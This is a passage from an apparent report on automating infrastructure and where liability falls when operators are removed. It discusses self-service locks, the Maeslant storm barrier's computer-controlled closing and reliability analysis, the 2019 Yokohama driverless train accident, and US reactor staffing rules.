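When a boater turns the lever at Kassel, someone on the spot has still decided that everyone is in the chamber and clear of the gates. The keeper used to make that decision, but the duty passed to the boater when automation replaced the keeper.

The owner still has many duties, including maintenance, working stop controls, readable instructions and help within a reasonable time. German law generally requires anyone who opens a facility to the public to take reasonable precautions against its dangers, and reduces damages if the victim was careless too. French law is usually more favorable to someone injured while using a public structure. The victim doesn't have to prove negligence, and the owner must show that it maintained the structure properly, but the victim's own fault can still reduce or defeat the claim.

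If a mooring line jams while the chamber is emptying, the boat can be left hanging. The owner would have a strong defence if the boater had tied a knot and walked away from the switches, but a poor one if the stop lever had failed. The case is harder if the boater hits the stop in time but can't refill the chamber. The Inland Waterways Association considers it essential that users can reverse a powered movement immediately, and opposes automatic opening sequences that users can't control once they have started. WSV describes only stopping the cycle and then resuming it. A lawyer for the injured boater could reasonably ask why the owner made users responsible for reacting but let them only stop the cycle, not reverse it.

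The arrangement is less fair when the victim did not start the lock. At Kassel, the crew of the first boat starts the cycle for everyone, including a canoeist who may still be close to the gate. If the gate hits the canoeist, they can sue the boater who turned the lever, but that boater has no employer to pay the damages and may not have enough insurance. The canoeist can also sue the owner, and Fröhlich's remark that the strips can't cover every user would be useful evidence that the danger was known.

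In the imagined Milwaukee case, replacing the operator with a detector moved liability towards a supplier whose damages aren't capped, whereas at a self-service lock some of it moves towards a holidaymaker. Where liability moves when an operator is removed depends a lot on who makes the last decision before the machinery moves.

### Could a road bridge work this way?

Some British canals have bridges that boaters open themselves. Where these bridges need road barriers and warning lights, the Inland Waterways Association wants them interlocked with the bridge mechanism. On quieter roads, it accepts that a boater may work the barriers by hand.

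This can be reasonably safe on a country lane, where the bridge is small, traffic is light, and the boater stands beside the bridge and can look along the deck before moving it. But the boater is in effect acting as a bridge tender for a few minutes, with no training and a wish to get through, and the danger is mostly to other people.

Most of what makes the arrangement work is missing at a city bridge. A skipper on the water can't see a pedestrian on the deck above, and a crew member would have to land, find the controls and check every lane and sidewalk while traffic queued. The owner also can't pass the duty to the people at risk, because pedestrians, unlike boaters, haven't been briefed and didn't choose to start the cycle. They have only the lights, bells and barriers to go on, and some of the Dutch victims misunderstood those.

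Passers-by could still have some control, as they do in a small way with the alarm button at the Den Uylbrug in Zaandam. An owner could go further and let anyone stop the span, but allow only a person with a clear view of the deck to start it. Pranksters would cause some delays, but a needless stop is usually much less serious than a needless lift, unless a vessel is already too close to stop.

Somebody, or something, still has to check the deck before the span moves. Experience at Kassel suggests that this check would be hard to automate. The scanners there only have to cover the area around the gates of a chamber less than seven metres wide, and their supplier still considered that area too large for a safety function. The deck of a city bridge is far bigger, and the people on it don't know that they are supposed to keep clear.

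## The Dutch storm surge barrier that closes itself

The Maeslant barrier lies across the Nieuwe Waterweg, the shipping channel between Rotterdam and the North Sea, and protects about two million people. Its two hollow steel gates, each 210 metres long and 22 metres high, rest in docks on either bank. When a storm threatens to flood the city, a computer decides whether to close the gates and does so without human approval. The lock at Kassel and the railway bridge at Demopolis also move without an operator, but a mistake at either would endanger only a handful of people.

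### Why the state chose a computer

The barrier dates from the 1990s. The alternative was to raise the dikes through the old centres of Rotterdam and Dordrecht, which would have taken decades. Because the barrier took the place of higher dikes, it had to be as reliable as a dike.

Chaudron, Tretmans and Wijbrans (1999), in *Lessons from the Application of Formal Methods to the Design*, explain why the reliability requirement ruled out a human decision-maker. The state allowed the entire barrier to fail no more than once in 1,000 closings. They put the chance that a person fails at a complex task, such as deciding when to close the barrier and then closing it, at one in 1,000 as well. Human error alone would therefore have used up the whole allowance, leaving none for failures of pumps or motors.

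The software was allowed to fail to close the barrier at most once in 10,000 times, and to fail to open it at most once in 100,000. In *Lessons learned in the application of formal methods to the design*, Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues give one in 100,000 for both. The older figures look more plausible, because each is a tenth of the failure rate the state allowed for the barrier as a whole.

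The weakest part of the argument is the human error rate of one in 1,000. Chaudron and colleagues don't give a source for it, and it describes people in general. An official with several hours to decide and colleagues to consult might make fewer errors, while one with the port's managers on the telephone might make more.

### From forecast to closed gates

The decision system is called BOS, after the Dutch for "decision and support system". A storm closure goes roughly like this.

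1. BOS collects weather forecasts, measurements of water levels and river flow, and reports on the state of the barrier's own equipment.
2. A flood model calculates the water levels to expect at Rotterdam and Dordrecht. According to CGI, the successor to the company that built BOS, it does this every ten minutes.
3. At a level of 2.60 metres in Rotterdam, BOS calls in the operational team. Dutch water levels are measured from NAP, a national reference height close to mean sea level.
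4. If the forecast reaches 3.0 metres at Rotterdam or 2.9 metres at Dordrecht, BOS starts the closing procedure.
5. The moment of closing depends on the Rhine. At a normal flow, the gates close once the sea has risen to 2 metres. Above 6,000 cubic metres per second, they close earlier, when the tide turns at low water, which leaves room behind the barrier for the river water.
6. BOS sends a message to the harbour control centre. It then orders the local control system to flood the docks, so that the gates float, and to open the dock doors.
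7. Motors push the gates into the channel while the control system adjusts the water inside them to keep them balanced. The gates then take on more water and sink onto a sill on the riverbed.
8. After the surge, pumps empty the gates, which float up and return to their docks.

The local control system reports each finished step to BOS, which then sends the next command.

If the harbour control centre does not confirm step 6's message to the harbour in time, BOS issues a warning and carries on. Goorden and colleagues at first assumed that BOS had to wait for this confirmation, but experts on the system corrected them.

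A bridge interlock does the reverse and keeps the span down when a signal is missing. A bridge that stays shut delays a vessel, but a storm barrier that stays open may let a flood through. The barrier's designers therefore could not make stopping the safe response to doubt, as designers of most machines can.

### Safety integrity levels

Chaudron and colleagues placed BOS in the highest safety integrity level (SIL) of the international standard now called IEC 61508. One of the standard's two scales covers safety functions that act on demand, no more than about once a year, and limits the chance of failure each time. The other covers functions that act more often or continuously, and limits dangerous failures per hour.

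| Level | On demand: chance of failure each time | Frequent or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A rate of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour means one failure in about 114 years of continuous use, and 10⁻⁸ means one in about 11,400 years. The barrier belongs on the first scale, while a detector that several times a day blocks a city bridge from opening would belong on the second.

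Testing could not have proved that BOS met its target. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 closings, engineers would need about 30,000 in a row without a failure. CGI estimated that testing would take at least 2,000 years. For software, the standard therefore relies largely on how developers work. At SIL 4 it "highly recommended" inspections, an independent test team and formal methods.

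### What the engineers proved

Formal methods describe software in mathematical language, precisely enough for people or programs to reason about it. Formal verification uses that description to show that a design meets a requirement. One technique is model checking, explained in slides from Interreg North Sea (2026), a European regional programme. A program takes a model of the design and a requirement, then either proves that the model satisfies the requirement or produces a counterexample showing how it fails.

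If one part of BOS waits for a water measurement while the part that supplies measurements waits for permission to send one, neither can proceed and the barrier stays open. Such a deadlock may depend on a coincidence of timing that testers never trigger, but a model checker examines every state the model can reach.

The developers used Z, a notation based on set theory and logic, to specify what each function should do. A Z description of sending a command, for instance, lists the conditions that must hold beforehand and the output that must follow. They used Promela to model the order in which parts of the system exchange messages, and checked those models with a program called Spin. The project took three years and produced 20,000 lines of formal specification and 450,000 lines of C++ code.

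Spin exposed significant errors in early designs, but the team had already found more mistakes while translating the plain-language specification into mathematics, because vague sentences could not be translated. The number of possible states grew too fast for Spin to check everything, and the team checked much of the Z specification by hand. Chaudron and colleagues report that "not a single line of program code was completely proved correct."

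They believed that formal methods had improved BOS, and reported that most problems were in modules with a poor formal specification or none. This is reasonable evidence, but nobody built a second BOS without formal methods for comparison.

The most important omission was that engineers never wrote a formal specification for the BOS script, the module that contains all the rules on when and how to operate the barrier. They had verified how the parts of the system communicated, but the decisions that the state had delegated to the system still depended on rules written in ordinary text.

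Goorden and colleagues, working with the barrier's owner Rijkswaterstaat, later tried to fill part of this gap. They described the equipment in 19 models and the rules in 95 requirements, and a program then took a few seconds to generate a controller that obeys all the requirements. Finding the requirements was much harder, because the old documents listed the steps without the reasons for them. One result was the wrong assumption about the harbour's confirmation, which software would have enforced in the same way as a correct one.

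The lower-level software has had more thorough checks. Visscher's *Formal verification on the Maeslant Barrier Locomobile software* models the program that pushes and pulls the gates and checks 17 properties, including some for faulty sensors. It leaves out a few situations that had too many states. *A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system* (Beers, Booy and colleagues, 2025) does the same for the program that controls all the other movements.

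However, Rijkswaterstaat has found that its contractors no longer have enough people who can read the 1990s specifications. It is now studying whether formal methods could make future barrier software demonstrably reliable without long delays, according to Interreg North Sea.

A proof also covers only the model, so the weather forecast can still be wrong and the pumps can still fail to start. And it needs written rules, which a learned detector doesn't have, so the European and American rules for AI in infrastructure have to rely on other kinds of evidence.

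### Adding up the failures

Engineers use a fault tree to estimate how often the whole barrier would fail. The tree starts from an unwanted event, such as "the barrier does not close", and branches down through the failures that could cause it. If any one of several failures is enough to cause the event, their probabilities roughly add. If several independent failures have to happen together, their probabilities multiply.

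Walraven (2019), in *Maeslant Barrier*, a presentation for Rijkswaterstaat, gives real figures for the pumps in the gates. A pump fails to start 8.6 times in a million, and once running it fails three times in a million hours. It has to run for eight hours. The chance that one pump fails during an operation is therefore

0.0000086 + (8 × 0.000003) = 0.0000326, or about 1 in 31,000.

If closing failed whenever any one of the 60 pumps did, a stricter condition than the real design imposes, the chance of failure would be 60 × 0.0000326, or about 0.00196. Adding the decision software at its target of 0.0001 brings the total to about 0.0021, or one failure in 490 closings. Although each pump is very reliable, 60 of them together would have exceeded the original limit of one failure in 1,000 closings.

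If every pump has a partner that can do its job, making 30 pairs, the probability that both pumps in a pair fail together is 0.0000326², or about one in a billion. All 30 pairs then add only 0.00000003 to the sum, which is negligible.

This figure is unrealistically low, because failures often share a cause. If 5% of pump failures came from something that disables both pumps in a pair, such as a flooded cable duct, the pairs would contribute about 0.00005, which is still small but about 1,500 times the figure for independent failures. Walraven gives an example of a shared cause from the barrier itself, where someone had tightened all the bolts too hard.

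The real fault tree has about 9,000 basic events and fills roughly 1,600 pages. It includes software faults, missing water-level data, lightning and human error. Rijkswaterstaat updates it twice a year.

### One in 100

In March 2000, less than three years after the barrier opened, van den Bunt and van Manen listed risks in its maintenance and considered whether the local service had enough staff (*Beheer en onderhoud Maeslantkering*, 2000).

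The barrier then failed its statutory assessment. Bijl (2006), in *Achterlandstudie Maeslantkering*, reported that it met neither the limit of one failure to close in 1,000 nor that of one failure to open in 10,000. Outside reviewers thought that one failure to close in 100, ten times the limit, was realistic, and only after a programme of improvements due to finish that October.

Bijl calculated that the change from one in 1,000 to one in 100 meant that dikes between the sea and Rotterdam must withstand water levels up to about 20 centimetres higher. At one in 50, the increase would have been nearly 40 centimetres. Rijkswaterstaat's *Systeemanalyse Rijn-Maasmonding* examined whether closing the barrier sooner, at a forecast of 2.80 metres, could compensate.

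Dutch law now allows the Maeslant barrier at most a one in 100 chance of failing each time it needs to close.

### People return as repairers

The barrier first closed for a storm on the night of 8 November 2007. H2O's *Eerste daadwerkelijke sluiting Maeslantkering goed verlopen* (2007) reported that a computer carried out the closure while nearly 20 specialists, in three teams, stood by to switch to manual control if something went wrong. The barrier closed and reopened successfully.

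The reliability figure now depends heavily on people like these. In *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact on the Maeslant barrier's Non-Closure*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Waasdorp (2025) found that the fault tree alone gives a chance of failing to close of about 7%. Analysts then lower that figure to account for the combinations of failures that staff have a procedure to correct. Waasdorp took 1%, exactly the legal limit, as the figure with staff included. On these numbers, staff would have to correct about six out of every seven failures that would otherwise keep the barrier from closing.

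This is consistent with the original reason for choosing a computer, because the computer makes the decision and people repair what breaks while it is carrying the decision out. They are also in a better position than a bridge operator in Gouda, who has to notice one stopped car after hundreds of uneventful openings. BOS calls the team in before they are needed, in a storm, when everyone expects trouble, and alarms show them where to look.

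Still, nobody has tested the assumed success rate of these repairs against what staff actually do. In a rough calculation, Waasdorp found that the barrier's chance of failing to close could be as high as 35% with poorly trained staff.

The relaxed limit also weakens the case for keeping people out of the decision. A human error rate of one in 1,000 would have used up the entire old limit, but it is only a tenth of the new one. Four experts gave Waasdorp their estimates of risks missing from the analysis. Several rated wrong decisions by people among the larger risks, but one thought human decisions made a successful closure more likely.

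### How well does it perform?

The barrier has closed for storms in November 2007, January 2018 and December 2023, and it has a test closure every year before the storm season. This record is too short to show whether the barrier meets its failure limit. Thirty closings without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 10%. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 closings without a failure.

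The estimate therefore depends entirely on the fault tree, which there are reasons to doubt. Waasdorp reports that Rijkswaterstaat's 2022 statutory assessment found the analysis impossible to verify independently because its assumptions and data were not transparent. The software that controls the dock doors made the largest single contribution to the estimate, and analysts had used an outdated method to assess its reliability. Moving that software up one reliability class would cut the estimate by a fifth. The thesis concludes that events missing from the analysis could raise the estimate tenfold or halve it.

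Keeping the equipment up to date has also been difficult. In 2007 staff expected to replace the control system, which carries out BOS's commands, between 2012 and 2015. After delays and an internal review in 2018, the minister told parliament in a letter published by Officiële Bekendmakingen that the project would start again. The barrier was meant to demonstrably meet its legal standard again before the 2021/22 storm season, so for a time the state relied on a barrier that it could not show to be reliable enough.

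The limit also applies to each closing, so the yearly risk grows with the number of closings. At one storm closure a decade, a 1% failure rate leaves the barrier open in a storm about once in 1,000 years. Walraven showed projections in which closures become up to 30 times as frequent. At three closures a year, the same failure rate would leave the barrier open in a storm about once in 33 years.

### Why the state could delegate this decision

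The computer's task suits fixed rules unusually well because it has to establish whether a forecast water level is above a set threshold, which anyone can check afterwards. Deciding whether a bridge deck is empty involves no such threshold. The owner's experts, at least, can also inspect the rules and trace a closure back to the one that triggered it.

Nobody stands on the gates, whereas an error at the Prins Bernhardbrug put two people in danger within seconds, and the driverless train that ran backwards in Yokohama had passengers on board. Ships can be in the barrier's way, but they are large, the harbour control centre tracks them, and the gates move slowly. The designers still accepted some risk to shipping to avoid a flood, because they let the barrier continue without the centre's confirmation.

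The barrier's owner, Rijkswaterstaat, is part of the ministry responsible for flood protection, so no city, railway or supplier had to persuade an outside regulator that the computer was good enough. The same government could weigh the port's losses against the danger to residents, and spend money on dikes if the barrier performed worse than expected.

That arrangement made delegation easier, though not necessarily safer. When the barrier missed its limit of one in 1,000, the state studied the consequences and ended up with a limit ten times looser, which the barrier could meet. A private company would have found it harder to get its own standard relaxed that much. The rarity of severe storms made a sleepy human operator a poor choice, but it also means that the software has been through few real storms that could expose its faults.

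### The harm in closing

A barrier that closes too readily can also do damage. A needless closure stops traffic to one of the world's busiest ports, and designers in the 1990s estimated the cost at millions of guilders. The river is a more serious danger. If the gates stay shut while the Rhine is high, the river water behind them can flood the land. It can also push the gates towards the sea, a direction they were not designed to withstand, and destroy them.

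If a needless closure costs shipping €5 million and a flood costs €5 billion, to take round figures, closing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a flood is above one in 1,000. The 3-metre threshold then errs towards closing, and the port accepts losing an occasional day.

To deal with the danger from the river, the designers set a stricter target for opening than for closing, timed closures at high river flow for the turn of the tide, and kept the closed gates almost afloat so that they can lift quickly. Rijkswaterstaat's *Evaluatie Voorliggende Keringen* (2026) points out, however, that no legal limit covers the chance that a barrier fails to reopen, although staff at the Maeslant barrier do monitor it. It recommends finding out how much this matters for flood safety and, where it does, setting a measurable requirement. That would be sensible, since the engineers who built BOS considered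 a failure to open more critical than a failure to close.

### Who would bear the loss

If the barrier stayed open in a severe storm, the water would first reach land outside the dikes, including low-lying quays in Rotterdam. Dutch policy makes residents and businesses there largely responsible for their own flood damage. Land behind the dikes would flood only if the dikes also failed or the water came over them.

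Private insurance would cover little of a disaster on that scale, because Dutch policies generally exclude floods caused by a failure of the main sea and river defences. A 1998 law allows the government to compensate part of the losses from a disaster, but it covers flooding by seawater only if the government decides to apply it. Households and businesses would therefore bear the loss at first, and taxpayers would then cover as much of it as ministers chose.

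Victims could also sue the state. Strict liability for defective structures covers flood defences, as the Dutch Supreme Court confirmed in 2010 in a case about a dike that gave way at Wilnis. But whether a flood defence counts as defective depends partly on what the authority knew and could afford. The state would probably argue that a barrier within its legal limit is not defective, and that this storm was the one in 100 for which the limit allows a failure. A detector's supplier might make the same argument in Milwaukee, but far more people would lose out if it succeeded in the Dutch case.

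The victims' lawyers would answer that nobody outside Rijkswaterstaat can verify the one-in-100 figure. They would also look for a specific mistake, such as a postponed repair. They could not blame an official for deciding wrongly, because no official made the decision. The staff on duty would be easier to blame, because on paper the barrier meets its limit only if they correct most of its failures in time.

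## The driverless train that left Yokohama's terminus backwards

Unlike the Maeslant barrier, which closes against a storm about once a decade, the Kanazawa Seaside Line in Yokohama operates all day. Its short, rubber-tyred trains carry passengers along a 10.8-kilometre route with no staff on board. On 1 June 2019, a five-car train due to leave the terminus at Shin-Sugita at 8.15 p.m. set off in the wrong direction, ran 24.5 metres and hit the buffers at 25 km/h. The buffers could only stop a train travelling at up to 10 km/h. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) records that 17 of the 25 passengers were injured, 12 of whom needed more than 30 days of treatment.

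### A broken wire and a stored direction

Two wires running the length of the train carried the direction signal to the motor controllers. A voltage on one meant outbound, away from Shin-Sugita, and a voltage on the other meant inbound.

1. In the first car, the outbound wire lay against the rough edge of a steel rail, probably from the time the car was built in 2013. It was a lightweight type with insulation 0.4 millimetres thick, and vibration gradually wore this away.
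2. On an outbound trip that left Shin-Sugita an hour before the accident, the wire touched the steel and burned through. The train kept going because the controllers kept their last direction whenever both wires were dead.
3. At the far end the train turned round. The inbound wire was intact, so the controllers switched to inbound and the train returned to Shin-Sugita normally.
4. At 20:14:41 the station's equipment set the direction to outbound. Both direction wires were now dead, and the controllers stayed on inbound.
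5. At 20:14:55 the order to depart arrived. The command to apply power used a separate wire, which worked, so the motors drove the train towards the buffers.
6. About eight seconds after the train began to move, it crashed. The jolt opened a door for an instant, and this finally triggered the emergency brake.

Several safeguards should have stopped the train sooner. The station's equipment compared the direction it had ordered with the direction the train reported, but the train took its report from another pair of wires, which selected the driving desk at one end or the other. Those wires were intact, so the two directions matched. The original design would have caught the broken wire because it took the report from the direction wires themselves. The company and the manufacturer changed it because a train that overshot its stopping point had to back up a little, which would have produced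 mismatch errors.

The train also had a function to detect backward movement, which compared the rotation of the wheels with the direction indicated by the two wires. The function did nothing when neither wire carried a voltage.

The last safeguard was a zone at the end of the track where a train moving too fast would brake automatically. The train picked up the zone's signal through an antenna in whichever car was supposed to be leading, and that car was now at the back. When the train hit the buffers, the antenna was still 86 millimetres short of the zone.

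Two dispatchers were watching the line's trains on monitors, but they had no warning before the train left. Their first sign of trouble was a message that its emergency brake had come on.

A driver would probably have done better. If the train could brake about as hard as it accelerated, a driver had roughly five seconds to apply the emergency brake and still stop short of the buffers. A driver facing the open track would have felt the train moving backwards almost at once. The board said that a crew is expected to notice this kind of fault, so an unattended train needs equipment to detect it.

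### What a machine should do when a signal disappears

Engineers call a system fail-safe if a fault leaves it in a safe state. For a train at a platform, the safe state is standing still, so a missing direction signal should prevent the motors from starting.

On ordinary Japanese trains, the power command reaches the motors only after the direction is set. Both the older and newer trains on this line sent the two commands separately. The older trains' controllers didn't store the direction, so a broken direction wire would have left them standing. The designers of the newer trains combined the older trains' circuit with a controller from ordinary trains that stored the last direction. The circuit and the controller both had good records, but together they allowed a train to leave without a valid direction. The stored direction was unnecessary, because in normal running one of the direction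 wires always carried a voltage.

MLIT's *無人で自動運転を行う鉄軌道の事故防止に関する検討会（第４回）* (2021), a set of papers from an expert panel at Japan's transport ministry, compares the newer trains with those of the country's six other driverless operators. None of the other operators' trains would have started with the direction wire broken, and all could detect backward movement in that condition.

A strict safety integrity level might not have helped, because apart from the wire every component worked as its maker intended. The controller was specified to keep the previous direction if both wires were dead, but its specification did not cover what it would do if a power command then arrived. The designers of the Maeslant barrier had considered a missing confirmation from the harbour and decided that the system should proceed without it, whereas nobody seems to have decided how the Yokohama train should handle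 a missing direction signal.

### Who thought someone else was checking

The line's operator and the train's manufacturer held 32 design meetings between December 2008 and June 2010, and another 31 sessions that included the equipment makers. The participants discussed broken wires in some circuits but not in this one.

The Japan Transport Safety Board doesn't name the manufacturers, but it describes what each believed:

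- The operating company thought the train's manufacturer was responsible for the whole train, including the equipment on board, and for fitting it to the existing line. The company said it had few staff and no design expertise of its own.
- The manufacturer thought its job was to assemble the train, while each equipment maker answered for the safety of its own device. It had never designed this type of train before, and said that equipment makers had withheld some details as trade secrets.
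- The maker of the motor controller assumed that the train's circuits would check the direction before sending a power command. The manufacturer believed that the controller used its memory only for braking.
- The manufacturer counted on the backward-movement function as a backup if the train went the wrong way. The company that made it regarded it as an extra, meant for a train rolling back on a slope, and assumed that a direction signal would be present.

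The missing requirement was that the motors should get no power without a valid direction. The manufacturer needed to give this requirement to the controller's maker or build it into the train's own circuits. The controller's maker needed to explain that its device would otherwise drive the motors in the direction stored in its memory. The board found it unclear who had been in charge of making the parts work safely together.

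A city that adds a detector to an old bridge could easily end up in the same position. The detector's maker might assume that the bridge controller ignores an out-of-date "clear" signal, while the controller's maker assumes that the detector never sends one.

### Claims and criminal responsibility

The board does not apportion blame or liability. There seems to be no public record of how much compensation the passengers received, or of criminal charges against anyone involved.

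The passengers' legal position was fairly strong. Under Japan's commercial code, a carrier must compensate a passenger injured on the journey unless it proves that it took proper care. The operating company could hardly avoid this by blaming its supplier, though it could try to recover the money from the supplier afterwards. Passengers could also have sued the manufacturers under Japan's product liability law, which requires proof of a defect but not of negligence. It would have helped them to show that six operators' trains would have stayed at the platform, as evidence that a safer design was available. A family suing a detector's supplier in Milwaukee would have to prove that a safer design was available. A pedestrian on a street bridge can't rely on the rule for carriers because they have no contract with the bridge's owner.

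A criminal case would have been harder because Japan's offence of causing injury through professional negligence applies to individuals and not to companies. Prosecutors would have had to find one engineer or manager to blame for what the participants in 63 meetings had overlooked. Japanese courts have been reluctant to convict people so far removed from a train's operation. After a derailment near Osaka killed 107 people in 2005, they acquitted four former presidents of the railway, one of whom had once been its safety chief.

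Another accident in the Yokohama area shows that when a driver is on board, an investigation can turn to how quickly that person responded to a warning. In September 2019, three months after the Seaside Line accident, a train hit a truck that had stopped on the tracks. The truck driver died and 30 people on the train were injured. The Japan Times (2021) reported that police referred the 30-year-old train driver to prosecutors for allegedly failing to brake immediately after an obstacle detector alerted him. They also referred the dead truck driver. Referral is not a charge, but it is the outcome that a bridge operator working alongside a detector has most reason to fear.

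### The way back to unattended running

The day after the accident, the ministry ordered the company to investigate. A day later it told the six other operators of driverless trains to take particular care wherever trains turned round. They posted staff on the platforms where trains started and had dispatchers watch departures more closely. The ministry's panel let them withdraw the platform staff on 14 June and end the extra monitoring on 19 July, once it was satisfied that their trains would not run backwards, or would stop if they did.

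Meanwhile the company ran its trains with drivers. The City of Yokohama's *金沢シーサイドラインの列車事故について【報告】* (2019), a report to a city council committee, put capacity at about 65% of normal, partly because there were too few drivers. The line had carried an average of 52,790 passengers a day in the previous financial year. The city, which owned 63% of the company, said that full service would require automatic running and that this needed the state's consent. An owner who removes train or bridge operators to save money would also lose the people who could take over when the automation is out of service.

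The panel's interim findings, MLIT's *「無人で自動運転を行う鉄軌道の事故防止に関する検討会」中間とりまとめ* (2019), list four changes:

- A train can't depart if both direction wires are dead, and the station's equipment now reads the direction from those wires.
- The motor controllers apply power only when one of the wires carries a voltage.
- The emergency brake comes on if the wheels turn while both wires are dead.
- The company removed the relay that let a train back up automatically after overshooting. A fault in it could have swapped the two directions, which would also have sent a train the wrong way. Staff now correct an overshoot by hand.

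Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute assessed the changes and found them effective. The panel accepted them partly for that reason and partly because other operators already used similar measures. Ministry staff then attended two nights of tests, which ended on the morning of 31 August, three months after the accident.

This review was demanding, but the authorities had been less thorough before the accident. The governor of Kanagawa Prefecture approved the new train's design in December 2009, two months after the company applied and six months before the last design meeting. The equipment makers supplied their detailed specifications only near the end of the design work, so the governor may well have approved the design before anyone could have read the sentence about the controller's memory.

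The board recommended that the ministry direct operators and manufacturers to decide who is responsible for the whole system, analyse hazards methodically before design begins, and verify the result afterwards. It also asked the ministry to consider formally requiring these steps. In March 2021 the ministry planned to interview manufacturers about how other operators had divided responsibility, and then to consider what future driverless systems would need.

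### Grades of train automation

An international standard for urban railways sorts trains into five grades of automation.

| Grade | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 0 | The driver runs the train by sight |
| 1 | The driver runs the train; equipment can brake it if it goes too fast or passes a stop signal |
| 2 | Equipment drives between stations; a driver in the cab starts the train and watches the track |
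| 3 | No driver in the cab; an attendant on board handles the doors and emergencies |
| 4 | No staff on board |

The Seaside Line went through most of this sequence. It opened in 1989 with drivers, ran automatically with crew on board from 1992, and ran without crew from 1994. The law sets no equivalent sequence for bridges, although the second tender that Moses and Costa recommend for new remote operations serves a similar purpose.

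Before grade 4 service begins, a regulator generally asks what has replaced each of the driver's duties, which include keeping people off the track, making sure that nobody is caught in a door, detecting fires and getting passengers out of a stopped train. The operator submits a hazard analysis and evidence that each measure works, and in Europe an independent assessor usually reviews them. According to the board, Japanese operators had seldom commissioned such systematic analysis for trains running in Japan, although foreign customers sometimes required it.

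### A manual train on an automatic line

The worst accident on Kuala Lumpur's driverless Kelana Jaya line involved a train that a person was driving. On 24 May 2021, an empty train broke down in a tunnel, and a driver boarded it to move it manually. It collided head-on with a train carrying 213 passengers. WapCar's *Neglect of SOPs the cause of LRT train head-on collision* reports that 210 people were injured, six of whom needed intensive care.

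The next day the transport minister, Wee Ka Siong, blamed the collision on "the mistake by the person driving the train in the wrong direction" (The Nation Thailand, *LRT train mishap*, 2021). Two weeks later an investigating committee gave a fuller account. Free Malaysia Today's *Critical SOPs were ignored in LRT crash* (2021) reported that the driver had failed to tell the control centre which section of track he was on. The control centre had also made mistakes. It had put a hold on the passenger train, then lifted it before the empty train was safely back in automatic mode. MalaysiaNow (2021) reported that the passenger train had left without accurate information. The committee made 23 recommendations, according to Malay Mail (2021).

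The minister's first explanation fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone quite well, since the driver was the person closest to a failure that also involved the control room. But the family of an injured 52-year-old man sued the line's operator, Prasarana, for RM1.8 million.

In normal service, the control system keeps trains apart. When a train runs manually, its safety depends on what the driver and the control room tell each other, but they get little practice at this on a driverless line. That is a good reason for Moses and Costa's rule that an operator at the bridge takes over when someone has to bypass a failed sensor.

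### Are unattended metros less safe?

No published figures seem to compare the accident rates of unattended and driven metros on equal terms. Even basic claims can be unreliable. In 1993 a driverless train in Osaka failed to stop at its terminus and more than 200 people were hurt, yet Scroll.in called the Yokohama accident Japan's first with an automated train since 1989.

A simple comparison would also mislead, because unattended lines are usually newer and more of them have platform doors, which prevent people from falling or jumping in front of trains. A low death rate on unattended lines might therefore be due to the doors rather than the lack of drivers.

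Drivers have also caused accidents that automation might have prevented. In 1975, a London Underground driver ran his train into the end of a tunnel at Moorgate station, and 43 people died. In Washington in 2009, by contrast, a train running automatically with an operator on board hit another train that the control system had failed to detect. The operator braked, but too late, and was one of nine people killed.

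There is no good evidence that unattended metros are more dangerous, and some reason to think a modern one is safer than an old line with drivers. But they fail in different ways. The fault in Yokohama's newer trains went unnoticed for more than eight years of daily service, until a wire broke. Remote staff may also misread a situation that would be obvious to someone on site. About ten minutes after an earthquake derailed a driverless train in Tokyo in 2021, a dispatcher switched the power back on to move it, and sparks and smoke came from under the floor.

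### What a street bridge lacks

Regulators can accept unattended trains largely because the railway keeps people away from them. The Seaside Line's track is closed to the public, and every station has platform gates that open only when a train has stopped in the right place. The system has to locate its trains, which it can do using equipment in the track, but it rarely has to detect pedestrians in the way. A street bridge is open to everyone until shortly before it moves. Its barriers control who enters, but the victims in Zaandam and Gouda were already past them.

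A single company also runs the line's trains and stations and can stop all its trains from one control room. A bridge owner has no such power over drivers, pedestrians or the crews of approaching vessels. Having a single operator did not prevent the confusion over the design in Yokohama, but because of it the ministry knew whom to order to fix the trains.

Stopping is nearly always safe for a metro train, but not for a bridge once the span is rising with someone on it, as happened at the Prins Bernhardbrug.

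The design error in Yokohama could recur on a bridge. If a camera freezes while the deck is empty, a learned detector may keep reporting an empty deck based on the old picture, much as the motor controllers kept their old direction. The system should treat a frozen or missing picture as a reason to keep the span down. The interlock should also read each barrier's position from a sensor on the barrier, since a record of the command to close doesn't show that the arm came down.

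These faults are fairly easy to test for. Investigators in Yokohama disconnected the outbound wire on another train in the depot and sent it the command to leave, and it ran backwards. Before letting a bridge open without an operator, its owner could similarly freeze each camera's picture, disconnect each sensor in turn and check that the span stays down.

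## Licensed operators at American reactors and water plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, has traditionally required licensed operators at the controls of nuclear power plants, and its rules specify how many. By contrast, Japan lets the Seaside Line run with nobody on board, and the Coast Guard will accept a remotely operated drawbridge that performs as though a tender were there. Two new sets of rules are starting to change the NRC's requirement for reactors that can stay safe on their own.

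### Who has to be in the control room

A reactor's controls, in the legal sense, are the devices that directly affect its power level or its reactivity, which is the tendency of the chain reaction to speed up or die away. The drives that move neutron-absorbing rods in and out of the core are an example. Section 50.54 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers who may use them:

- Under paragraph (i) of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule, the plant's owner may let only a licensed operator or senior operator move the controls, with an exception for supervised trainees.
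- Paragraph (j) covers other equipment that could change the reactor's power. Staff may use it only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls.
- Paragraph (k) requires an operator or senior operator at the controls at all times while the reactor is running.
- Paragraph (l) requires the owner to appoint senior operators to direct the others.
- Paragraph (m) sets the size of the crew. A plant with one running reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on site for each shift. Two running reactors that share a control room need two and three.

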